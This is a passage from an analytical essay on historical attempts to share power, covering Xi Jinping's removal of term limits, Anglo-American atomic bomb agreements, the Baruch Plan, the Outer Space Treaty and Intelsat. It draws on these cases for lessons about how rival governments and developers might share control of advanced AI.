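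In 2012 Hu gave up the party and military posts together, and Xi took both, then the presidency a few months later. Outside observers saw this as further proof that the system worked. Fewsmith recalls that Svolik himself, writing while Xi was still heir apparent, said Xi would be expected to serve no more than two terms and to answer to institutions that balanced the party's main coalitions.

### Xi's first five years

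Xi started with few close associates in the leadership, and at least three of the other six members of the Standing Committee came from Jiang's network. On Meng's assumption, this was his colleagues' best chance to restrain him, but they gave him a mandate to clean up corruption.

Less than a month after Xi took over, investigators detained Li Chuncheng, a provincial official close to Zhou Yongkang. Zhou had just retired from the Standing Committee, where he oversaw the police and security services. In 2014 they moved against Zhou and Xu Caihou, and later arrested Guo Boxiong. Fewsmith is certain that current and retired members of the Standing Committee had to approve all three cases.

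Objecting to any one of these arrests would have been awkward. Corruption was real and widespread, the accused had already retired, and anyone who defended them risked questions about his own finances. But the arrests frightened the officials who owed their careers to these men. Xu had approved the promotion of 83 full generals, so his disgrace gave Xi leverage over much of the high command. Jiang and Hu had waited until they were fairly secure before prosecuting even provincial party chiefs. Xi started with the security services and the army, which his colleagues would have needed in order to remove him by force.

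By the party congress of October 2017, the anti-corruption campaign had removed 17 full members of the Central Committee, the body of about 200 that formally elects the party's leaders. The previous record was four. Only 38 percent of the full members kept their seats, compared with about half at a normal congress. Close associates of Xi took ten of the 15 open Politburo seats outside the Standing Committee. Nobody from the next generation joined the Standing Committee, so there was no heir apparent.

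### The end of the term limit

On 11 March 2018 the National People's Congress voted by 2,958 to 2, with three abstentions, to remove the limit on the president's terms. The amended *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2018) still limits the premier to two consecutive terms.

The change gave Xi little formal power. He could already keep the other two posts indefinitely, and Deng had dealt with foreign leaders without ever being president. Czin thinks Xi mainly wanted to show that he could do it. The theory of power-sharing suggests why showing this would be useful. If a leader stays past a fixed date, all his allies learn at the same moment that he has broken the deal, so they can more easily act together. Xi had the date removed five years in advance, when he was already strong, and the lopsided public vote gave any potential opponent reason to expect no support.

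In October 2022 Xi began a third term as general secretary and head of the military, and in March 2023 the National People's Congress gave him a third term as president. He kept an ally, General Zhang Youxia, on the Politburo at 72. Wang Yang and Premier Li Keqiang, both 67 and young enough to stay under the old custom, had to leave the leadership.

### Decayed institutions or empty norms

Some scholars think that China had real but incomplete institutions and that Xi dismantled them. ChinaFile's *Reversing Reform* credits "partial political institutionalization" with keeping the country stable after Mao. Shirk (2018), in *China in Xi's "New Era"*, describes fixed terms, retirement ages and regular meetings as checks on dictatorial power, with peaceful succession central to them. There is good evidence for this view. Jiang handed the party to a man he had not chosen. In 2002 he lowered the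 retirement age to 68 to get rid of another rival, Li Ruihuan, and five years later the same limit ended the career of Zeng, Jiang's closest ally.

Fewsmith argues that the party never had institutions in this sense, because no third party enforced its rules. Leaders followed the rules only when it suited them. Deng condemned leaders who chose their successors, then chose three of his own, the last of whom was Jiang, and also chose Hu Jintao to succeed Jiang. Jiang exempted himself from the age limit that forced Qiao to retire. Each leader tried to fill the key posts with followers, and Hu differed from the others mainly in failing to do so.

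Hu's full retirement in 2012 is only weak evidence against Fewsmith's view. Hu could have tried to keep the military post as Jiang had, but he was a weak leader, so his retirement shows little about whether the custom could bind a strong one. Jiang's case in 2002 is a better test, and he complied only in part. Xi was the first leader since Deng who was clearly powerful enough to ignore the limits, and he did. This favours Fewsmith's view of the rules that mattered most, although the customs probably did slow Jiang down.

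If the institutions were real and then decayed, a promise backed only by a balance of power can last for decades and gain some force of its own. Better rules might have preserved it for longer, such as a written term limit on the party and military posts, which would have made it obvious when a leader was trying to keep real power. If Fewsmith is right, the promise only described the balance of power at the time, and Xi's colleagues should have focused less on the rules and more on who was getting which job.

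Either way, Xi's colleagues lost their best chance to stop him several years before the vote on term limits. Rivals who relied on a similar balance to restrain a leading AI developer would also have to act while its lead was growing, probably before it had openly broken any promise. They would need to know how large the lead was, and each would have to trust the others to act too.

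## Sharing the atomic bomb, 1941 to 1946

Members of a ruling party can sometimes remove a leader who takes too much power, as Xi's colleagues might have done in his first years, but states racing to build a weapon have no similar check on one another. Governments tried twice in the 1940s to share control of the atomic bomb. In 1943, two years before anyone had a working bomb, the United States and Britain agreed to develop it together and to use it only with each other's consent. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, offered to hand it over in stages to an international authority.

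### Britain's lead

Britain was ahead of the United States at first. In 1940 Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, when others had assumed tons. In July 1941 a British government committee concluded that a bomb was feasible before the war ended, perhaps within two years, but that the full-scale factories would have to be in the United States. American research was slower and aimed mainly at producing power, and the official in charge of it had locked the British reports in a safe.

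President Roosevelt learned of the British findings that October. Two days later he wrote to Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, suggesting that the two efforts might be "coordinated or even jointly conducted". Churchill did not reply until December and offered only general goodwill, and the two programmes stayed separate. British officials doubted that the Americans could keep the project secret, although a Soviet spy had already obtained the British committee's report. They also worried that the United States would withdraw from world affairs after the war and leave Britain to face the Soviet Union alone.

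Insurance theory predicts a warmer reply than Britain gave. Britain led in knowledge, but its own experts doubted that it could afford to build a bomb, so ministers had good reason to expect the Americans to overtake Britain. A joint project would have secured Britain a share while it still had something to trade.

The United States entered the war in December 1941 and soon spent far more than Britain could. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British project, warned Churchill that their pioneering work was a "dwindling asset" and they would soon have little to contribute to a merger. Anderson was making the argument for insurance about nine months too late. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had already decided that they could manage without British help. In December 1942 Roosevelt agreed to share only what Britain could use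 during the war. Britain retaliated by no longer sending scientists, and the Americans then stopped sharing altogether.

British officials estimated that if Britain continued alone, a uranium plant might cost £50 million, and the whole project would need 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel. The project would probably not produce a bomb in time to affect the war in Europe. The officials unanimously recommended approaching Washington again.

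### The promises at Quebec and Hyde Park

By March 1943 Bush and Conant wanted help from a few British specialists, especially James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron. Churchill also pressed Roosevelt in person. On 19 August the two leaders signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), promising never to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or telling anyone else about it. Scientists working on the same problems would exchange information fully, but sharing information about the design and operation of large plants, where the American lead was greatest, would depend on later arrangements. Britain also let the president decide its share of any post-war atomic industry.

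Britain gained a veto over a weapon that the United States was mostly paying for, and gave up its claim to a nuclear industry that did not yet exist. Churchill thought this was the best deal he could get. He cared much more about Britain having its own bomb after the war than about commercial profits.

A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would settle disputes about what the agreement meant, but it answered to the governments, so neither side could appeal to anyone independent. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, exploited the agreement's vague wording to limit what British scientists could see. The Americans were stricter about Britain's obligations. When they discovered in 1944 that Britain had secretly promised to share nuclear information with France after the war, they objected that this broke the agreement, and Britain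 went back on its promise.

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill met again at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had warned both men that year about a post-war arms race. In the Hyde Park memorandum, the two leaders rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb in order to seek an international agreement on it. They also agreed that full Anglo-American military and commercial collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement", so on paper neither country could end it unilaterally.

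On 4 July 1945 the senior British officer on the joint committee gave his government's consent to using the bomb against Japan. The Americans had followed the agreement, but Britain also wanted to end the war, so nobody found out whether the United States would have accepted a refusal.

### A promise Congress had not seen

Roosevelt died in April 1945, and Churchill lost office in July. Hardly anyone left in Washington knew about the Hyde Park memorandum, and nobody could find the American copy. Someone had filed it with naval papers, apparently thinking that "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the bomb project, referred to ships' boilers. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for a copy, and Churchill sent him a photograph with a letter that the State Department later published as *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. Groves continued to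 doubt that the memorandum was genuine.

In November 1945 President Truman signed a short statement with the British and Canadian prime ministers calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Britain then asked for help in building plutonium reactors. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes the dispute that followed. Truman replied that the promised cooperation covered only basic science. Clement Attlee, Churchill's successor, argued that Britain had given up its own wartime work for the joint project and deserved something in return. American officials also pointed out that the United Nations Charter required members to register their treaties, so they could not keep a new agreement secret, and publishing one might upset the talks on international control that were about to begin.

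Congress ended most of the remaining cooperation in August 1946 with the Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act. The act prohibited exchanges with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed (Wu, 1972, *The Baruch Plan*). It also set penalties for passing on "restricted data", mainly information about weapons and the materials in them. A treaty could override these rules, but only if the Senate or Congress had approved it. Roosevelt had made his promises to Churchill on his own authority, without telling Congress.

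Congress probably would not have approved the promises. When a congressional committee heard about the Quebec Agreement in May 1947, its members were furious that Britain had a veto over American weapons. Roosevelt could probably give Britain that veto only by keeping it secret, and because it was secret, nobody in Congress had a reason to defend it. If Congress had approved the promises, some members might have objected when Truman abandoned them, or at least written an exception into the act. If the heads of two AI companies made a promise without telling their boards and governments, nobody there would have a reason to defend it either.

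Churchill had been nearly as secretive at home. He first read the agreement to the House of Commons in April 1954, and members asked whether his wartime Cabinet had approved it. He replied that the Cabinet records showed only that an official had crossed out the words "Tube Alloys" in red ink (Hansard (1954)).

Britain still had uranium ore to bargain with. Under a 1946 arrangement, Britain and the United States divided new ore equally, so it piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, and late that year the United States reopened negotiations, mainly to get more ore. In the January 1948 settlement, Britain gave up its right of consent along with the rest of the Quebec Agreement. The United States got most of the available ore, and Britain got information exchanges in nine areas, as far as American law allowed. Arneson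 acknowledged that in practice the United States shared less than Britain wanted.

Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952, but this did not restore the partnership with the United States. In November 1957 it successfully tested a hydrogen bomb design for the first time. The following summer Congress relaxed the McMahon Act, and the two countries signed a Mutual Defence Agreement that let them exchange nuclear materials, technology and information.

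| Date | What Britain had to offer | What the United States offered or gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 1941 | The more advanced research | A possible joint project |
| December 1942 | Help the Americans thought they could do without | Very little information, and soon none |
| August 1943 | A few specialists and the goodwill of a wartime ally | Limited information and a veto over use, in return for control of Britain's share of post-war industry |
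| April 1946 | Little that the Americans urgently needed | Basic science only |
| January 1948 | Surplus uranium ore and the surrender of its veto | Exchanges in nine areas |
| July 1958 | A hydrogen bomb programme of its own | Materials, technology and weapons information |

The terms depended much more on Britain's bargaining position than on its written rights. The Hyde Park memorandum promised full collaboration, but Britain received almost none in the years when it had the least to offer in return.

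Insurance theory explains what Britain wanted from the deal. By 1943 Britain could not win the race and feared being left without a bomb after the war, so it gave up industrial rights in exchange for a promise of protection. But the United States was not similarly afraid of losing to Britain. It signed because it wanted a few British scientists and needed its ally, and both needs shrank once the war ended.

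### Ownership instead of inspection

The United States expected to lose its lead over the Soviet Union. In October 1945 Truman said publicly that no country could keep a monopoly on atomic weapons for long, and Wu considers this expectation a major reason the US government sought international control. In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to negotiate such control. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, led the committee that prepared the American position. The committee's technical advisers, led by David Lilienthal, included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

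Their proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, rejected the obvious solution of banning atomic weapons and sending inspectors to enforce the ban. Producing fuel for a power station and producing explosive for a bomb involve mostly the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended to do with each plant. The AI inspection agencies some people now propose would face the same problem. The advisers also thought that the many foreign inspectors needed would cause resentment and that governments would still suspect each other of cheating.

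The advisers recommended that an international authority own and run the dangerous activities, including uranium mines and reactors that produced plutonium. A government that opened its own mine would then be breaking the rules whatever it intended, and other countries could respond long before it had a bomb. Governments and companies could still run safer reactors using "denatured" fuel, which the advisers believed they could contaminate to make it useless in weapons. They were too hopeful about this, as nobody had shown by 1972 that denaturing worked in practice.

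The advisers proposed no penalties. They estimated that a government seizing the authority's plants would need about a year to build enough bombs to be a serious threat, and they expected other countries to go to war with it in that time. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes this approach as relying on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. The approach was closer to a self-enforcing agreement than to third-party enforcement, because it depended on other countries being able and willing to respond.

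The United States would not disarm first. By April 1946 the army had discharged nearly seven million soldiers, while the Soviet Union kept its large forces. Bush argued that giving up the bomb in a single step would leave the Soviet Union militarily superior. At the Acheson committee's insistence, the advisers added a section on moving to international control in stages. They were unhappy about this because they thought it implied distrust of the Soviet Union. The report let the United States keep making bombs at first, without specifying when it had to stop.

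### The Baruch Plan and Gromyko's reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier in his seventies whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch kept most of the report's scheme but weakened the international ownership of mines, partly because mining executives objected. He also added swift punishment, which could mean war, for any country that made a bomb or seized one of the authority's plants. The UN Security Council would decide on the punishment, and its five permanent members, including the United States and the Soviet Union, would lose their usual veto.

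Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues unanimously opposed the penalties as unworkable. Baruch thought their plan offered only a warning, perhaps as little as three months before a violator had bombs. His own plan removed the veto, which made it easier for the council to authorise a war, but other countries would still have had to fight it. If the United States had broken the agreement while it was the only country with atomic weapons, it is hard to see who would have punished it.

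Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed nearly the opposite order of events.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Set up the international authority | Ban the production and use of atomic weapons |
| Existing bombs | The United States destroys them at a later stage, with no date | The United States destroys them within three months of the agreement |
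| Dangerous plants | The authority owns or controls them | Governments keep them |
| Checking | Inspectors have free access to each country | A committee studies the question |
| Punishment | Security Council, without the veto | National laws, with the Security Council's veto intact |
| If the deal collapsed halfway | The United States still has its bombs and factories | The United States has lost its bombs, and the Soviet Union still has its army |

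Each government's proposal would have left that government in the stronger position if the other side cheated or the talks broke down, as the last row shows. The stages in the American plan also fell short of the small, reciprocal steps that Forethought recommends, because the United States would have kept its decisive weapon until late in the process while the Soviet Union opened its territory and stopped trying to catch up.

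Gromyko said that the inspections the Americans proposed violated national sovereignty and that international ownership would let outsiders interfere in a country's internal affairs. Inspectors could also have shown potential enemies what to attack and how badly the war had weakened the Soviet Union. The Soviet government had few supporters in the United Nations, so without a veto it could expect to lose any important vote. It asked when the United States would destroy its bombs, and the Americans answered only that they would do so once the safeguards protected everyone.

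The Soviet Union could also build its own bomb instead of signing. It had resumed atomic research in 1944. Espionage helped, although historians disagree about how much time it saved. Accepting the plan would have protected the Soviet Union from an American atomic attack but required it to give up its own bomb. A country that expects to catch up has good reason to wait, since it can demand better terms later. The Soviet Union's own proposals would have kept the negotiations going without slowing its research.

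At the end of December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based largely on the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote was not binding because the report still had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The council failed to agree and sent the matter back to the commission. In 1947 the Soviet Union made two small concessions, accepting periodic inspections of declared plants and majority votes by inspectors "in appropriate cases". Wu thinks the Americans missed an opportunity by not exploring the second. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and the talks ended that November.

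### Whether the United States wanted a deal

Some evidence suggests that the American government did not expect the Baruch Plan to succeed and was not much troubled by this. In July 1946, during the talks, it tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and Truman wrote to Baruch that they should not "throw away our gun" until they were sure others could not arm. Officials spent very little time discussing what the Soviet Union might accept. Bernhard Bechhoefer, who worked on arms control at the State Department, later observed that by January 1947 the army had shrunk so much that Soviet acceptance would have left the United States "naked". Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the administration had given up real hope of international control by the middle of 1946, and that support for such schemes can be "tenuous and cynical".

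Baruch's demand to remove the veto is especially hard to take at face value. The United States had insisted on a veto when it helped found the United Nations, because it would not let other countries send its troops to war. In 1948 a Senate committee said that all the great powers would still vigorously oppose giving up the veto over the use of force. Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to accept a rule that the Senate might well have refused to accept for the United States.

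The plan was more than propaganda. Lilienthal's group tried to design a workable plan and worried about offending the Soviet Union. Congress wrote the McMahon Act so that an approved treaty on international control would override it. Baruch seems to have believed in his proposal, since he had first wanted to negotiate the abolition of all weapons and gave that up only when Secretary of State James Byrnes refused. The United States might have signed if the Soviet Union had accepted every term, but the American government was unwilling to offer terms that the Soviet Union was at all likely to accept.

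The American case gives insurance theory some support, though less than the offer alone would suggest. The United States expected to lose its monopoly, knew of no defence against atomic weapons, and proposed limits that would bind everyone. But it relied on the bomb to offset the Soviet army, and proposed to give it up only once the safeguards were working. It also kept the right to decide when that condition had been met.

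Differences within the government also fit the theory. In 1945 Bush and Conant estimated that the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years, and they were among the first to press for a policy on international control. Groves thought it would take 20 years, and he wanted the stages detailed enough to show how the United States would be protected if another country cheated. Byrnes, who assumed that the Soviet Union knew almost nothing about the bomb, had little enthusiasm for the negotiations. The officials who expected to lose the monopoly soon were more interested in limits than those who thought it would last. Four officials are too few to prove much, and Bush and Conant may have favoured control for other reasons, but their views are evidence of private expectations, which is missing for Mexico's ruling party in 1994.

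The best time for an agreement may have been 1944, when Bohr made his appeal and nobody yet had a bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill knew they were well ahead and chose secrecy. In September 1945, Stimson suggested that the United States bring the Soviet Union into atomic development before suspicion grew, but he was about to leave office and his colleagues did not take up the idea.

The American monopoly was also much weaker than a decisive strategic advantage. It did not stop the Soviet Union from imposing communist governments on Eastern Europe, and it lasted only four years. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate after an attack, whereas the value of more advanced AI has no obvious limit. They also think AI would be harder to monitor. The leader in an AI race might therefore have less reason than Truman to expect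 its rivals to catch up, and so less reason to make even a guarded offer.

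## Sharing outer space, 1963 to 1973

The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on who should control the atomic bomb, but in 1967, while both were still trying to land people on the Moon, they promised that neither would claim it. In the same decade the United States, which was well ahead in communications satellites, gave its allies part-ownership of a global satellite network and votes on how to run it. Both commitments largely held, though neither required the leader to give up as much as sharing the bomb would have.

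### The joint mission

In May 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. By 1963 the cost had risen so much that he was having second thoughts, according to Scientific American's *The Forgotten JFK Proposal*. In *Address Before the 18th General Assembly of the United Nations*, Kennedy (1963) said that "space offers no problems of sovereignty", asked why the first flight to the Moon should be a national competition, and invited the Soviet Union to make the trip jointly. Smith (1963), in *Russ praise president's U.N. speech*, reported that Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko, who had rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946, called the speech "very good".

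Kennedy also accepted a Soviet proposal to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons in space, and the talks progressed quickly. On 17 October the General Assembly called on all countries not to put weapons of mass destruction into orbit. In December it adopted a declaration of principles under which no country could take possession of outer space or any celestial body. Neither resolution was legally binding, and under both the two powers would give up only things they did not yet have.

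The joint mission never happened. *Scientific American* blames Kennedy's assassination that November, but his government kept working on the idea after his death, and President Johnson received a report on possible joint projects in January 1964. NASA's collection of historical documents attributes their failure to the Soviet Union's decision that year to rush ahead with its own landing. Congress had also barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without its consent. To fly together, each country would have had to show the other rockets closely related to its missiles and share the prestige of being first, which was its main reason for racing.

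### Giving up claims to the Moon

On 7 May 1966, Johnson (1966) called for a treaty under which no country could "advance a claim of sovereignty" on the Moon. Four days later his ambassador to the United Nations, Arthur Goldberg, gave the Soviet mission a written outline with the same provision, as a United Nations record shows. Each side published a draft in June. The Soviet draft covered all of outer space, and the Americans accepted the wider scope. The Americans wanted their astronauts to be able to enter any base on the Moon at any time, but settled for reciprocal visits with reasonable notice. The Soviet Union dropped its demand that any country hosting one power's tracking stations offer the other power the same terms.

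The General Assembly endorsed the text on 19 December, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, and the treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967. Article II, as published by the UN's space office, UNOOSA, bans national appropriation of outer space or the Moon by a claim of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". A country therefore gains no title by landing first, planting a flag or building a base. Other articles guarantee free access to every part of the Moon, ban military bases there and prohibit weapons of mass destruction in orbit.

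Neither side could be sure of winning when it signed the treaty. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and put the first person into orbit, and in February 1966 its robotic probe made the first soft landing on the Moon. The United States was spending heavily and catching up. On the evening of the signing, a fire killed three American astronauts during a launch pad test, and three months later a Soviet cosmonaut died when his capsule crashed. Each government had reason to fear that the other would reach the Moon first and claim territory or build a base, so the timing fits insurance theory.

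Both countries also had reasons to want the treaty that did not depend on who won the race. Each flew spy satellites over the other's territory, and the flights were easier to justify if nobody could own any part of space. An article in The Space Review argues that Johnson wanted the treaty so that he could cut space spending and put the money into Vietnam, and cites a secret State Department policy document from 1966 as proof. The Office of the Historian quotes a State Department paper from Johnson's later years, which found "no compelling reasons for early, major commitments" to further goals in space. Neither document shows that Johnson had stopped wanting to land on the Moon first, and he kept funding the landing. But the second is good evidence that some officials privately saw little value in continuing the race afterwards.

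The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in April 1967, according to a treaty history reposted by Defense Daily, whereas Roosevelt's secret promises to Churchill about the bomb never had Senate approval.

### An uncertain winner or a prize of little value

In July 1969 the United States won the race to the Moon. That year Congress told NASA to plant the American flag on missions that the United States alone had paid for, and stated in the same law that this was not a claim of sovereignty. No country has claimed territory on the Moon since. The Outer Space Treaty has 118 parties, according to Wikipedia.

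Uncertainty can explain why both sides signed, but not why the United States complied after 1969, when it knew it had won. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the winner would gain 2 from exclusive possession of the Moon and the loser would lose 10. At even odds, each side gives up an expected gain of 1 to avoid an expected loss of 5, so both sign. The winner could later gain only 2 by breaking the promise, so a modest penalty would deter it. Now suppose the winner would gain 50 and the loser would lose 60. Both sides are about as eager to sign as before, because each gives up an expected gain of 25 to avoid an expected loss of 30, but the winner could now gain 50 by breaking the promise.

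The real Moon was much closer to the first case. Nobody knew of anything there worth the cost of bringing back. An American claim would have weakened the principle that protected American spy satellites, and the Soviet Union, which was still landing robots on the Moon in 1970, could have answered with claims of its own. The treaty also let the United States keep all the credit for being first, which was the part of the prize both sides valued most.

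The Soviet Union tested the treaty's limits where it restricted something more useful. In the late 1960s it developed a missile that could put a nuclear warhead into a low orbit and bring it down before it circled the Earth. The American government decided not to call the tests a violation, because the weapon did not complete an orbit and the test flights carried no nuclear warheads.

The 1979 Moon Agreement came closer to a power-sharing commitment than anything in the 1967 treaty. It declared the Moon's natural resources "the common heritage of mankind" and committed its members to set up an international regime for mining once mining was about to become feasible. The regime would share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries. The United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* lists 17 parties, none of them a leading space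 power. The United States, Russia and China never signed, while France and India signed but did not ratify. Saudi Arabia gave notice in January 2023 that it was leaving, six months after it joined the Artemis Accords, a rival set of principles that the United States launched in 2020.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon* lists one more party, Colombia, along with its declaration that the part of the geostationary orbit corresponding to Colombia belongs to it. Satellites in that orbit stay above a fixed point on the equator, which makes it one of the most commercially valuable parts of space.

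The Moon Agreement's failure does not show whether uncertainty or value mattered more. By 1979 everyone knew which countries could reach the Moon, so a theory based on uncertainty also predicts that those countries would refuse to share. Recent national laws are a better test because they come from countries that had already accepted the ban on appropriation and now see a possible profit. A 2015 American law, which companies had lobbied for according to Wikipedia, lets US citizens own the resources they extract in space but states that the United States is not claiming any territory. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords take the same position on extraction, and Oman became the 61st country to sign them in January 2026 (*Oman signed the Artemis Accords*, 2026).

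Some governments consider these laws incompatible with Article II, while others defend them as consistent with it and necessary for innovation, according to the National Space Society's *COPUOS 2025 Report* (2025) on that year's meeting of the UN's space committee. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) quotes one of the disputed sentences, which would establish that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute" appropriation. The working group's chairman produced a clearer draft of the principles in September 2026. But the principles are not binding, and member states are still negotiating them ahead of a meeting in April 2027, according to Ünüvar's *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (2026).

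No country has openly broken the 1967 promise, but several have interpreted it narrowly as space resources began to look valuable. This suggests that the resources' low value did more than uncertainty to keep the promise intact. A promise to share control of advanced AI would lack that protection, because rivals are racing for AI in the belief that it will be very valuable.

### What America's partners could withhold

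*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar, 2025) describes how the United States came to share communications satellites, which were valuable from the start. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company with a mandate to build a global system with other countries. Telephone companies and other carriers owned half of Comsat, and the public owned the other half. Comsat easily raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before any foreign government agreed to join. No foreign government had put serious pressure on the United States to share.

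The American government wanted partners partly because it disliked the likely alternative, a satellite network planned by AT&T, which handled nearly all international calls from the United States. AT&T's satellites would have orbited at medium altitude, needed expensive ground stations and mostly connected rich countries. Officials preferred satellites that kept pace with the Earth's rotation, which poorer countries could use with simpler stations. They hoped this system would spread American influence in the developing world and give the United States a quick victory in a space race it was losing.

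Partners could withhold several things the satellite network needed. A call from New York to Paris needed a ground station in or near France, and the French government could refuse to build one or to let Americans build it. Most foreign governments ran their own telephone services, so they controlled access to their markets and could keep sending calls through undersea cables. Countries also allocated radio frequencies through an international body in which each had one vote. Imposing the terms would also have made it hard for the United States to present the network as a triumph of cooperation.

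European governments considered threatening to build a rival network, but they had no rocket that could launch one, so they decided to negotiate together for the best terms they could get. The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia to balance the Europeans. It also kept the talks out of the United Nations, where it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and developing countries to demand equal votes.

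### Votes under the 1964 agreement

Intelsat, the organisation that owned the network, began under interim arrangements on 20 August 1964. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (published by the UK Foreign Office in 1966) gave each member ownership and votes in proportion to the share it paid of the estimated $200 million cost. Comsat started with 61 percent, Britain with 8.4, and France and West Germany with 6.1 each. Comsat also managed the system. Members could use inventions from newly contracted work without paying royalties, except inventions concerning rockets, the technology the Europeans most lacked.

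The governing committee was supposed to seek unanimity and usually reached it. When it didn't, a simple majority settled routine matters, so Comsat could decide them alone. On fourteen important matters, including budgets, large contracts, launches and the choice of satellite, Comsat needed at least 12.5 percentage points from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5, so Comsat also needed some European votes.

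If members could not agree within 60 days on certain decisions needed to get the first satellites working, the requirement fell from 12.5 points to 8.5, the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. The European bloc could therefore delay the project for two months but could not stop it. The other members could not overrule Comsat either. Countries that joined later could hold no more than 17 percent between them, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion, so Comsat's share could never fall below about 50.6 percent.

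In return for these terms, the Europeans got a promise to renegotiate. The committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States had to convene a conference within three months of receiving its report. Everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so a fixed date favoured Europe. American negotiators understood this and accepted the date to get a quick agreement. They cared most about the early decisions, especially what kind of satellite to build, and expected to control those.

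However, the interim agreement stayed in force until a permanent one replaced it, so Comsat kept its majority while the talks continued. The parties had aimed for a new agreement by 1970, but it took effect only in February 1973.

| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Permanent agreement, in force from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Comsat's votes | 61 percent at first, and always a majority | No more than 40 percent, however much it used the system |
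| Important decisions | Comsat plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 after 60 days in some cases | At least four board members with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three board members whatever their votes |
| Could Comsat block a decision alone? | Yes | Not if nearly all the other board members opposed it |
| Manager | Comsat | Comsat until 1979, then Intelsat's own staff |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed after a formal procedure |

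The permanent agreement also created an assembly in which each country had one vote. Some Americans had hoped that Comsat would run the system indefinitely. But by the time of the talks, the United States had promised every member a say in policy, and it needed foreign ground stations every day. It could also bear the consequences of giving way, because it lost control only of an international telephone network and its armed forces kept separate satellites for secret communications.

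The United States still had the rockets, and in 1974 it launched Symphonie, a French and West German communications satellite, on condition that the owners did not use it commercially. The condition protected Intelsat from competition but gave the Europeans a strong reason to finish their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. In *INTELSAT*, Levy (1975) used both technology and politics to explain the change from one global satellite agency to several. Competition from regional satellites and undersea cables grew in the following decades, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

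The United States shared control because it wanted a kind of network that it could not run without its partners, much as the ANC shared power with people whose cooperation it needed to govern. Insurance theory explains little of the American side of this bargain, because the United States was not afraid of losing the satellite race to France or Britain. The partners got better terms in 1973 because they could still withhold their cooperation and because the agreement obliged the United States to negotiate.

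A renegotiation date helps whichever side is gaining strength. In an AI race, that might be the leader, if its systems speed up its own research. It could then demand more at a renegotiation a few years later than it could have at the start. Weaker parties should ask for a renegotiation date only if they expect to catch up.

### Intelsat as a model for AI

Researchers looking for precedents for an international AGI project usually turn to the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory. Hadshar thinks Intelsat is a useful addition because satellites, like AGI, had commercial as well as strategic value, and because the American government chose to share them while it was ahead. She notes that Intelsat was set up only two years after Congress passed the 1962 law and covered the world five years later. She attributes this speed partly to the small number of negotiating parties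 and partly to the interim agreement, which let them postpone their hardest disputes.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes that a small group of democracies found a joint project. Members would have votes in proportion to their investment, with 52 percent going to the United States, and would prohibit anyone else from training the most advanced models. The main aims are to give the project a temporary monopoly on developing AGI and to make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. Joint development might also help enforce a sharing agreement.

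With 52 percent, the United States would have roughly the position Comsat had under the interim agreement. The other members' ability to check the United States would therefore depend on which decisions needed more than a majority, and on what those members could do if the United States ignored the vote.

A commenter on the online forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that it would be hard or impossible for a multinational project to keep its technology from spreading, and that this alone might be enough reason not to build one. Intelsat offers limited reassurance. American export controls made it difficult for the organisation to get technical information from military satellite programmes, and AGI would have far more military uses than a telephone satellite. Hadshar suggests admitting only close allies such as Britain, Canada, Australia and New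 Zealand, or giving full access to the founders and less to everyone else. Both options would make secrets easier to protect but leave more countries outside the agreement.

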